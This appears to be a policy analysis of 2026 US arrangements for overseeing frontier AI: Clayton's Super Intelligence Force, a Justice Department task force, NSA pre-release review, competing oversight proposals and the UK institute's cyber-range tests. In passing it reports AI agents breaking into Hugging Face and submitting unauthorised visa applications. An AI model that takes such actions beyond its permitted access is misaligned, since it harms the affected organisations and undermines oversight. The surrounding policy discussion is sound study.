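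The Force's informal footing also makes it unclear which records law applies to it. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from federal agencies, but courts have exempted White House units that only advise and assist the president. The Force would probably be exempt if it does no more than coordinate and recommend. The Presidential Records Act would then require officials to preserve its papers, but the public could not request them until at least five years after Trump leaves office. People could still request related records from agencies, such as the FTC chairman's correspondence about the Force, though agencies may withhold internal deliberations and classified material.

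Another statute, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, generally requires committees that include outsiders to hold open meetings and release their documents. The charter lists two outside participants, Sacks to advise on technology and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice to advise on national security. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that the act applies to a group of officials and outsiders only if the outsiders have a vote or a veto. Rice and Sacks reportedly only give advice, so the act probably does not apply.

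### Who runs the Force and what it must produce

Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the civil service. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Force. N1 also lists officials from the NSA and the Department of Health and Human Services as members.

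This makes the Force less of a security body than its chairman's title suggests. Two of its four leaders run civilian agencies, and Ferguson's agency has the clearest power over AI companies. Reuters reported that it was already investigating several of them. But none of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and has the government's longest record of testing frontier models with their developers.

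Clayton is a lawyer who has never worked in the technology industry. He spent more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped set up the cybersecurity practice, and was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan before he became intelligence director on August 3, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He had run the intelligence agencies for two months when Trump also made him AI coordinator. His experience prepares him better for audits, disclosure and enforcement than for judging a model's abilities, which may suit a coordinator who can ask others to do the testing.

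The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. The deadline is February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement, or between February 9 and 13 if counted from the first meeting. Wiles can extend the Force's life or transfer its functions to another agency, so the arrangement could become permanent.

The charter calls for a report on AI risks, including cybersecurity, threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The Force must also propose ways for government and industry to prepare for threats to the country. It will cover finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and the charter singles out biosecurity and the water supply. This scope is much broader than the cyber focus of Executive Order 14409.

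At its first meeting, the Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for three studies. RedState lists their subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last could cover the loss of control that the summer's incidents exposed. Sacks co-chairs the council, so he will help write the studies and then advise the Force that receives them. The council is an advisory committee with members from outside government, so open-meeting rules should normally apply to it, though they probably do not apply to the Force. The council's studies may therefore be the most public part of the process.

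The charter also raises the question of whether AI developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. A Reuters report relayed in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes the task more modestly, as a review of existing reporting channels and the government's present powers. The two accounts are compatible, but they point to different outcomes. A general duty to report would normally need an act of Congress, since it would go further than the reporting duty Biden based on the Defense Production Act.

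Clayton has also taken on the follow-up to the Accord. He told CNBC on October 16 that the first meeting had set out a "protocol and path" for making sure the companies carry out their commitments. Nothing the White House had published by then gave the Force that role. The administration met the signatories again in early December, but the Accord sets no penalty for a company that fails to hire an auditor by the agreed date.

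The Force is unlikely to recommend strict binding rules, because Trump's post gave American leadership as its first purpose and he has resisted tighter regulation. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and argued that being first would also help the country deal with AI's dangers. This view is coherent, but it makes safety depend on speed, and the July break-in involved a leading American developer, not a foreign rival.

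### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has a separate group with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. The department created it in a memorandum dated October 13 and announced it on November 5. Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it under Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

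According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department's task force organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps offices from interfering with each other's work, recommends priorities, and writes guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance measures. It also advises on legislation and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. Its declared targets are foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud "or other unlawful conduct". As an example of existing work, the law firm cites a March 2026 indictment in which Manhattan prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing American AI technology to China.

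Unlike the Force, the department can compel people to act, because its prosecutors can obtain subpoenas, bring charges and sue. When the task force asks, prosecutors are supposed to notify it before they open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle. Bracewell's lawyers found no separate approval requirement in the memorandum, but they still expect the notifications to slow investigations and give defence lawyers another place in Washington to argue their case.

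The task force also absorbed the AI Litigation Task Force, which Attorney General Pam Bondi had set up on January 9, 2026, for quite a different purpose. That unit was to challenge state AI laws as unconstitutional or otherwise illegal, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Bondi's memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats Trump's complaint that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The new task force has taken over the unit's cases, staff and reporting duties.

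Because of the merger, the Justice Department officials who deal with Clayton about AI risks also run the lawsuits against state AI laws. Those laws are some of the few binding rules that AI companies face, since California and other states have passed broad laws on AI and Congress has not. An administration could reasonably want one federal policy instead of fifty state ones, but federal policy currently consists mostly of voluntary commitments and a report that is not yet due.

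### How Clayton's role differs from the NSA director's

| | NSA director | Director of national intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the AI role | Executive Order 14409 | Presidential announcement and unpublished charter |
| Subject | Cyber capabilities of AI models | AI policy across the government |
| Main product | A determination on covered models | A report with recommendations |
| Immediate effect | Opens the way to a voluntary 30-day review | None until the president, an agency or Congress acts |
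| Duration | Until a president changes the order | 120 days, unless Wiles extends it |

Clayton ranks above the NSA's director within the intelligence community, but that does not mean AI developers can appeal to him against the NSA's decisions. Executive Order 14409 does not include him among the officials the NSA's director must consult, and the defence secretary has direct authority over the NSA.

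The National Security Act, which Congress amended in 2004 to create Clayton's office, makes him head of the intelligence community and the president's principal adviser on intelligence. He sets the agencies' priorities and draws up the national intelligence budget. When recommending a new NSA director to the president, the defence secretary must either have Clayton's agreement or report that he objects. These powers give Clayton influence over how much money and attention the NSA devotes to AI.

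But Congress was wary of giving the office too much control. The 2004 law required the president to issue guidelines ensuring that the director would respect the legal responsibilities of the cabinet departments. The director cannot also run another intelligence agency, and has no authority to conduct electronic surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act unless a statute or executive order provides it. The 2004 law does not authorize the director to regulate companies, prosecute anyone or protect consumers.

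Suppose the NSA found that a new model could shut down water treatment plants. The agency's director could designate it as a covered model. Clayton could have intelligence analysts assess which foreign governments might try to steal it, bring the relevant departments together, and advise the president. If the developer insisted on releasing the model, Trump would have to turn to a department with statutory authority to intervene, as with the June export controls on Anthropic.

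Much of Clayton's new work, such as meeting with consumer groups and churches or following up on company audits, has little to do with intelligence. He does it as the president's delegate, and his influence depends on the president's support. Since no statute assigns the coordinating job to his office, Trump could give it to the commerce secretary without asking Congress.

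## Four views of who should oversee frontier AI

Most people who follow AI policy take one of four positions on who should have the jobs that Trump gave to Clayton and the NSA's director. The administration and some outside experts want security agencies to lead. Critics of the June order want a civilian body in charge, with the security agencies advising it. David Sacks opposes any requirement that developers get government approval before releasing a model. Representative Lori Trahan wants binding rules and independent auditors, whichever agency administers them.

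The argument between security and civilian agencies is about who should judge a model. Sacks and Trahan disagree mainly about what should happen after a model is judged, and whether a company may ignore the judgement. The two arguments are independent, so some people appear below under more than one position.

### Security agencies should lead

Pieced together from the June order, Clayton's interviews and the reactions of sympathetic experts, the case for the security agencies runs roughly as follows:

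1. The gravest danger from frontier AI is that a hostile state or criminal group will use a model to attack American networks, or will steal one.
2. To judge how much a model adds to that danger, a tester has to know what attackers can already do.
3. Much of this knowledge is secret, and only the security agencies have it, along with the cleared staff and secure buildings needed to use it.
4. The security agencies should therefore judge which models are dangerous.

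Officials have mostly argued for the first premise. Trump wrote in the order that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations that require coordinated action" (quoted in Federal News Network). Clayton also cited risks "particularly from our adversaries" in arguing for staying ahead in AI (quoted in The Korea Times).

To see why the second premise matters, suppose a new model finds a way to take over a type of controller that electricity companies use. A civilian tester could confirm that the attack works. An NSA analyst might also know that a foreign intelligence service has used the same attack for years, so the model adds little to the danger, or that the service has been looking for such a flaw, so the model adds a lot. Anyone who tests an unreleased model also becomes a target for people who want to steal it, and the security agencies already have networks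 built to keep foreign spies out.

Merve Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, accepts part of this reasoning. She wrote that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, but she objects to how much else becomes secret along with the test.

Some of the best outside support comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that had already proposed a national security plan for frontier AI after Anthropic announced Mythos. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien) collects its researchers' comments. In it, Brianna Rosen calls frontier AI systems "a national security challenge", particularly as government agencies and infrastructure operators build advanced models into sensitive systems. Her point broadens the first premise, because a government that depends on AI models has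 to worry about faults in its own models as well as enemies with good ones.

But the institute's researchers did not want the NSA to do the job alone. Theo Bearman noted that the benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators, and doubted that government testers could keep up with the number of new models. He also wanted the government to consider models' chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities and their ability to speed up AI research. Joe O'Brien asked the NSA to examine models that companies use internally and never intend to release. These requests are sensible, but they weaken the case for choosing the NSA, because its skill at breaking into computers makes it well suited to judge hacking tools but much less suited to judge pathogens.

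Clayton has made a different argument, comparing AI with aviation, where he said the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". He made the comparison in a CNBC interview on September 30, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He added that the SEC had promoted both capital raising and investor protection while he chaired it. Both analogies support government oversight, but the Federal Aviation Administration and the SEC are civilian agencies with powers from Congress. Aviation is also an awkward precedent for combining promotion with safety, because Congress narrowed the FAA's duty to promote air travel in 1996, after a fatal crash raised questions about whether that duty conflicted with safety.

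Clayton's view of his own office supports the same conclusion. At his confirmation hearing on July 15, he told senators that it should coordinate the intelligence agencies, settle disputes between them and stay out of daily operations, much as a board of directors oversees a company, MeriTalk reported. Someone in that role could bring departments together on AI, but his description gives no reason to choose intelligence officials for the job over someone at the Commerce Department.

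Industry praise for the June order is weak evidence for this position. Victoria Espinel, chief executive of the Business Software Alliance, told Federal News Network that the order took a "voluntary and phased approach" and would start a "structured and transparent process". The benchmark is classified, which makes "transparent" an odd description. Her members evidently liked being able to decline, and they might have liked the order just as much if Trump had given the decision to NIST.

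### A civilian body should lead, with security agencies advising

Hickok is president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. She says that when agencies approve drugs, regulate vehicle safety or issue environmental permits, they use some combination of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts and journalists can later examine. She considers judgements about powerful AI systems at least as important to the public, and argues that an intelligence agency cannot offer the same checks because its "core mission and culture" are "built around secrecy". She therefore wants a public evaluation standard, and points to NIST and CAISI as civilian bodies that already do public-facing work of this kind.

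Her complaint about checks is that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on Congress's behalf. She also objects that academics, journalists and small AI companies cannot find out where the threshold lies, so they cannot tell whether the NSA applies it consistently.

Two law firms with no stake in the choice of agency gave descriptions that support Hickok's account of the facts. Wilson Sonsini expected the review to operate as "a classified intelligence function" rather than through public rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and has to consider comments on it. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Someone who accepts the security case could still think the secrecy is justified.

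Hickok also argues that American companies will lose customers abroad, because very few foreign governments will trust the NSA, an American intelligence agency, to certify AI systems for their own use. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, made the same point on social media, though he doesn't share Hickok's general distrust of the order and was glad that Trump had signed it. He wanted CAISI to hold the core capacity, because a standards body is "transparent by design" and would guard against a gradual expansion of the security agencies' role. The NSA would still contribute a confidential test of its own.

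Hickok also prefers a civilian lead for privacy reasons. The NSA would get early access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people, and the order does not mention privacy or civil liberties. Unlike NIST, the NSA has an interest in what such systems can infer about people, because its job is to collect intelligence.

There is also a security argument for openness. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official now at the security company Finite State, told Federal News Network that classified benchmarking and nondisclosure requirements would delay access to the models for the people who defend computer networks. If he is right, the civilian approach would be better for both security and accountability. The order does allow trusted partners to receive models early, but that helps only the defenders whom the government and the developer choose.

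Hickok's comparison with drug and vehicle regulators has a weakness. Much of their openness comes from statutes that govern how they use their powers over products, and CAISI has neither those powers nor those statutory duties. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hickok, who cites this as evidence that secrecy is spreading. The request also shows that a civilian agency under the president's control may be no more open than the NSA unless Congress requires it to publish.

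The Federation of American Scientists, which develops science policy proposals, takes a middle position. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This objection depends partly on how one reads the order's ambiguous sentence about the "determination", but the NSA helps build the benchmark on any reading. The federation proposes that independent research centres assess the standards and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, while officials with security clearances keep the final decision. It therefore agrees with Hickok's criticism of unchecked judgement, but not that a civilian body must make the final decision.

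The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges in another proposal that civilian agencies need more expertise. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* calls for a research centre that would give the Commerce Department the technical knowledge to evaluate models. The centre could compete with AI companies for staff better than an ordinary government office could. Someone who wants a civilian lead could therefore agree that the security agencies have skills that Commerce lacks, but conclude that the government should build those skills at Commerce.

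### Government should not stand between a developer and release

Sacks reportedly lobbied against the draft order that Trump declined to sign in May, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Their argument, in the form that Sacks has given it since, has these steps:

1. The United States is in a close race with China, so any delay to an American model has a cost.
2. Officials who may examine a model before release will tend to ask for more time and more conditions, until a voluntary review works like a licence.
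3. Courts and prosecutors can deal with harm under laws that already exist.
4. The government should therefore not require approval before a release.

Trump shares the first premise. According to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said in September that he did not want to give up the country's lead over China. He acknowledged a need for some regulation but did not say what it should be, and he attributed the warnings about AI to unnamed "negative forces".

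Sacks focused on how long a review would delay a model's release. "In the AI race, every day counts," he wrote in the post that Federal News Network quoted. After Trump signed the order, Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer", because companies could run the government's review alongside their other preparations for release. If a company already spends a month on its own safety tests, a 30-day review during that month adds no delay, whereas a 90-day review could add two months. Sacks had checked with the lawyers who draft executive orders that the 30 days were calendar days, not business days.

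He also understood the order to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not routine updates. The published text has no such limit, though the secret threshold might have the same effect. So he could accept a short review of a few unusual models, but he would presumably object again if officials extended the period or began to examine every new version.

The second premise is a prediction about how agencies behave. Sacks acknowledged that officials might gradually expand the review into an "FDA for AI", but he relied on the order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing and on his belief that Trump would not let it happen. Neither would restrain a later president. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the order was building the infrastructure for a licensing regime, and asked what the intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model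 safer.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, described how a voluntary review could become stricter in practice without a change to the order's text. The order sets no firm deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered or to advise on which partners may have it. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government could therefore wait much longer than 30 days, and officials could make some companies wait longer than others. But Chilson thought the order might still improve on the informal dealings it replaced, which already let officials treat companies arbitrarily.

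The order's drafting history partly supports both the fear and the reassurance. Tom's Hardware reported that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, so some officials evidently wanted more than a voluntary scheme. But Trump moved towards a lighter arrangement in later drafts, the opposite of what Sacks's premise would lead one to expect. What happens after the next serious incident will test whether the fear or the reassurance is justified.

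For the third premise, Sacks relies on product liability, the law that lets people sue the maker of a defective product that harms them. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reported that he wanted liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. She noted that Europe had already chosen liability, with strict rules due to start on December 9. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Europe also regulates AI models directly through its AI Act, so it is not an example of liability working alone.

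Liability lets companies release models quickly and gives them a reason to test carefully, because they pay if their models cause harm. It works best when victims can trace the harm to a product and the maker can afford to compensate them. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer will say that the criminal caused the harm, and a court judgement several years later would do little for the patients. A large enough attack could also cost more than the developer is worth. These are the cases that alarmed officials about Mythos.

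Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a different reason to keep the government out: officials would have a say in choosing trusted partners. He told The Register, a technology news site, that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. His argument does not depend on China or on how long a review takes, since even a review finished on time would be dangerous if officials could use it to reward friends and punish critics.

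Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, shares this worry but draws a more limited conclusion. He told Federal News Network that the government must not use the order to punish companies "for political or other arbitrary reasons", and he called a mandatory licensing regime deeply concerning. But he also said testing and benchmarking programmes were important. Someone who fears political misuse could therefore accept testing but ask for rules that limit officials' discretion.

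Musk and Zuckerberg later accepted some checks on their companies when SpaceXAI and Meta signed the September Accord. At the White House, Zuckerberg said companies had agreed to several layers of audits and controls, and stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The two men can accept these checks and still oppose government approval, because the companies hire the auditors and the Accord gives officials no say over a release.

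### The rules should be binding and independently audited

Trahan argues that no federal statute governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems, no independent auditor verifies their safety claims, and no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong. As a result, she says, companies operate "on the honor system". She also thinks the government cannot verify every model itself and should not try. She therefore concludes that Congress should write binding duties and have accredited private organisations check whether companies comply.

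Under Trahan's proposal, the largest AI companies would have to publish their safety and security plans and follow them. The government would accredit private organisations to work inside the companies and assess their practices. If a company fell short, the auditors could call in federal and state enforcers. Companies would not be allowed to silence employees who wanted to expose wrongdoing. Her argument does not depend on which federal agency runs the system, though her references to federal and state regulators suggest a civilian one.

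The external audits under the Accord have little in common with those in Trahan's system. The Accord's signatories choose their own auditors, while under Trahan's system the government would decide who was qualified, and an enforcer could step in after a bad report. According to Reuters, the signatories agreed in December to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

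Binding rules have support outside Trahan's party and inside the industry. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said after the June order that it was now Congress's turn to address catastrophic risk, provided it did not give ground to China or restrict free expression. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, about two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer may want such rules partly because they would also bind its rivals and because one national law might replace many state laws. These possible motives are a reason to look closely at which duties OpenAI wants Congress to impose, though they don't make the proposal a bad one.

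Independent auditors also need enough time and access to find problems. Bearman noted that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions because AI companies gave them too little time. A law that required an audit but let the company limit it to a few days could produce a reassuring certificate but little useful information. Bearman therefore wanted standards for evaluators' access to models, as well as clear expectations about what companies must do with the findings before release.

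Clayton has moved some way towards binding duties. In October he said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His task force is considering requiring companies to report incidents. As a reason, he cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems. With a reporting duty, the government would learn about incidents sooner, but companies would not have to get anyone's approval for a model.

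### Who oversees, and how binding the rules are

The table sorts the main existing arrangements and proposals by who the overseer is and whether companies can refuse oversight. Treating these as separate questions makes the four positions easier to compare.

| Who is in charge | Companies may refuse | Companies must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Security officials | NSA review under Executive Order 14409 | Incident reporting, which Clayton's task force is considering |
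| Civilian officials | CAISI's testing agreements | Trahan's proposal for audits and enforcement |
| No government reviewer before release | White House Accord | Product liability in the courts, which Sacks prefers |

The administration has combined an NSA review with Sacks's refusal to require approval. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* describes this as walking a "tightrope" between regulating AI and letting companies innovate faster than adversaries. Giving oversight to a security agency therefore does not by itself make it strict, and a civilian agency with statutory powers could be much more intrusive than the NSA is now.

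Hickok criticises the June scheme because it depends on companies choosing to take part, but she says Trump should have issued an executive order creating a public standard. Such an order would make the test more open without making it compulsory. Doing both would require something like Trahan's legislation.

Ball opposed the NSA's voluntary review as a step towards licensing, but he agreed with Trahan that frontier models need a federal law, and he wanted that law to override state rules. He objected to secret thresholds that a president had created alone, which a public statute would avoid.

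There are also many degrees between voluntary and compulsory. Arnold & Porter noted that the Accord could influence what counts as reasonable conduct even for companies that did not sign it. If a bank sued a developer whose model had broken into the bank's systems, a court deciding whether the developer had been careless could ask why it had not hired an outside auditor when its main competitors had promised to do so. The liability that Sacks prefers could therefore give legal weight to voluntary promises.

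AI companies can face demanding requirements under existing law too. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton's task force is concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Clayton has said that the laws that apply include consumer protection and product liability. Private plaintiffs, the FTC and the Justice Department would do most of the enforcement, so the intelligence director's programme would rely largely on courts and civilian agencies.

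The positions have much in common. None of these people claims that companies should be free to cause harm without consequences, and Clayton, Sacks and Trahan all want developers to answer for their products. Most accept that someone should test at least the models with the most dangerous cyber capabilities before they spread widely. Even Sacks accepted a 30-day review, which he read as narrow in scope. Hickok does not object to stronger cyber defence, and Hammond wanted the NSA to keep a confidential test. IAPS, which favours a national security approach, supports some form of outside check, as do Trahan and the companies that signed the Accord.

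They disagree most about who may see the results and who, if anyone, may delay a release. Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a rare disaster, but much of it depends on five questions that evidence can help to answer. The case for the security agencies depends on whether the NSA can test dangerous capabilities better than CAISI or outside laboratories. Hickok's case depends on how secrecy affects the public's ability to check the government's judgement. Londoño's depends on whether officials would use oversight politically, against companies they dislike. The fourth question, which concerns Sacks, is whether a review would harm competition by slowing American developers or favouring some of them over others. The last is whether anyone can correct an agency's errors, which is harder when its reasons are secret and companies cannot appeal.

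## Which agencies can test dangerous capabilities well

The NSA does not appear to have published any evaluations of AI models, so outsiders cannot directly check whether it is the best judge of how well a model can hack. But they can examine what such a test requires and which agencies have it.

### What a cyber evaluation needs

Testers need a version of the model without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse to help with attacks, and many add filters that block such requests. If the public version refuses to break into a network, the tester learns something about the safeguards but little about whether the model is capable of the attack. That capability matters because an attacker could bypass the safeguards or steal the model's weights.

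Only the developer of a closed model can supply that version. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complained that under the June order a company can decline to share its model but "can't decline the label", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The order may allow the NSA to label a closed model without the developer's help, but the agency would probably have to test the version on sale and could easily underestimate the model's capabilities.

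The model also needs something realistic to attack. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the simplest kind of exercise, it has to exploit a weakness in one system to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a whole practice network, where the model must use what it steals from one machine to get into the next. A good range also has defenders who watch for intruders and shut them out. Building one requires knowing how real attackers work. Security firms publish a lot about the break-ins they investigate, but intelligence agencies also know about attacks that the victims never noticed.

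Computing power matters in testing because a model works through a problem by producing tokens, the fragments of words it reads and writes. With more tokens it can try more approaches, so a tester who stops it early will underestimate what an attacker who lets it run longer could do.

An agency's testers have to understand both AI and hacking. A hacker with little experience of AI might call a model weak when the fault lies in the scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and keep notes. An AI researcher might test the model on a network with security holes that no real company would leave open, and overestimate the danger when it breaks in.

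### The UK's simulated attack on a company network

The most detailed public example of such testing comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must map it, steal passwords, move between machines and take programs apart to see how they work, in order to steal data from a protected database. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up, in which the model has a standard scaffold and the Kali Linux toolkit that professional testers use.

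*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's multi-step cyber range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack machinery.

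Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving when they reached it. The scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum of what the models can do.

The institute published the number of attempts, so readers can work out how uncertain the scores are. For three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%. Luck could explain part of the rise from three successes to six.

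The institute also disclosed that its ranges had no active defenders and that the models paid no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although the institute had not tested that. Anyone can catch this mistake by reading the original, but very few people could correct an official who made the same mistake when briefing Congress on a classified test. Publication is still only a partial check, since outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they do not have.

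The British results also show how quickly tests become too easy. The institute uses a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the set can no longer show which of two very good models is better. The NSA's benchmark will have the same problem unless somebody keeps writing harder tests.

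### How CAISI and the NSA compare

| Need | NSA | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without safeguards | Not disclosed | Developers often supply them | Tests models before release; safeguard settings not stated |
| Realistic targets | Secret | Few details public | Two ranges, without active defenders |
| Knowledge of attackers | Its own intelligence and operations | Other agencies, through classified work | National Cyber Security Centre |
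| Computing power | Shortage of chips on classified networks in May 2026 | Not disclosed | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Staff and money | Classified | $10 million a year from Congress | About eight times CAISI's budget and over three times its staff |

CAISI's access to models is better documented. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk, it had already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in August 2024, to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The May agreements also allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major labs*.

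Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI therefore has experience and a working relationship with developers, but the count doesn't show how deep each evaluation went.

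Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. But there are not many of them. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer counts about $15 million, because it includes part of a loan from a government technology fund. The Associated Press puts the UK institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer at almost six times. These ratios differ mainly because they start from different figures for CAISI, and both imply that the UK institute has $80 million to $90 million a year.

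A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", since people who can do this testing earn far more at private companies.

The centre has also been unstable. The White House removed one director within days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The Commerce Department has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November it still had no permanent head, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated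 Press, via ABC News, 2026).

Transformer points out that the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. That may mean CAISI found less, or that it reported its findings privately, since the administration had told it in June to stop publishing assessments.

The NSA has many people who know how to break into computers, and tracking foreign hackers is part of its job. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, says in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent. Neither civilian body alone can match the NSA's knowledge of attackers.

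The NSA's experience with AI models is harder to judge. In 2023, General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced an AI Security Center to help protect the AI that the military and intelligence agencies were adopting (SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*). It is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Its web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines its field as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which means keeping attackers from stealing a model or tampering with its data. Measuring how well a model can attack others is a related but different task.

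The public guidance listed by the NSA fits that description. It includes a 2025 paper on securing the data behind AI systems and another on using AI in industrial equipment. The agency also claims "decades-long" expertise in super intelligence, but the administration's definition of that term could include any statistical software, so the claim is little evidence that the NSA can test a frontier model.

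The classified record may be much better than the public one. The 2024 memorandum directed the NSA to build fast tests of AI models' offensive cyber skill, and Horizon cites reporting that the NSA's AI centre works with CAISI on evaluations. But in 2026 spy agencies had too few advanced chips on their classified networks to fully install or test the latest AI tools, according to The Next Web. In May the White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy more chips, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). That is 900 times CAISI's annual appropriation, but it is meant for several agencies and for general AI use as well as testing.

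Until the chips arrive, the NSA could run its tests on a developer's computers. But the secret benchmark would then leave the agency's networks, so the developer would need a facility approved for classified work.

CISA, the civilian agency that is supposed to help build the benchmark, is poorly placed to act as a counterweight. Horizon noted in June that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

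### A tester that also wants to use the models

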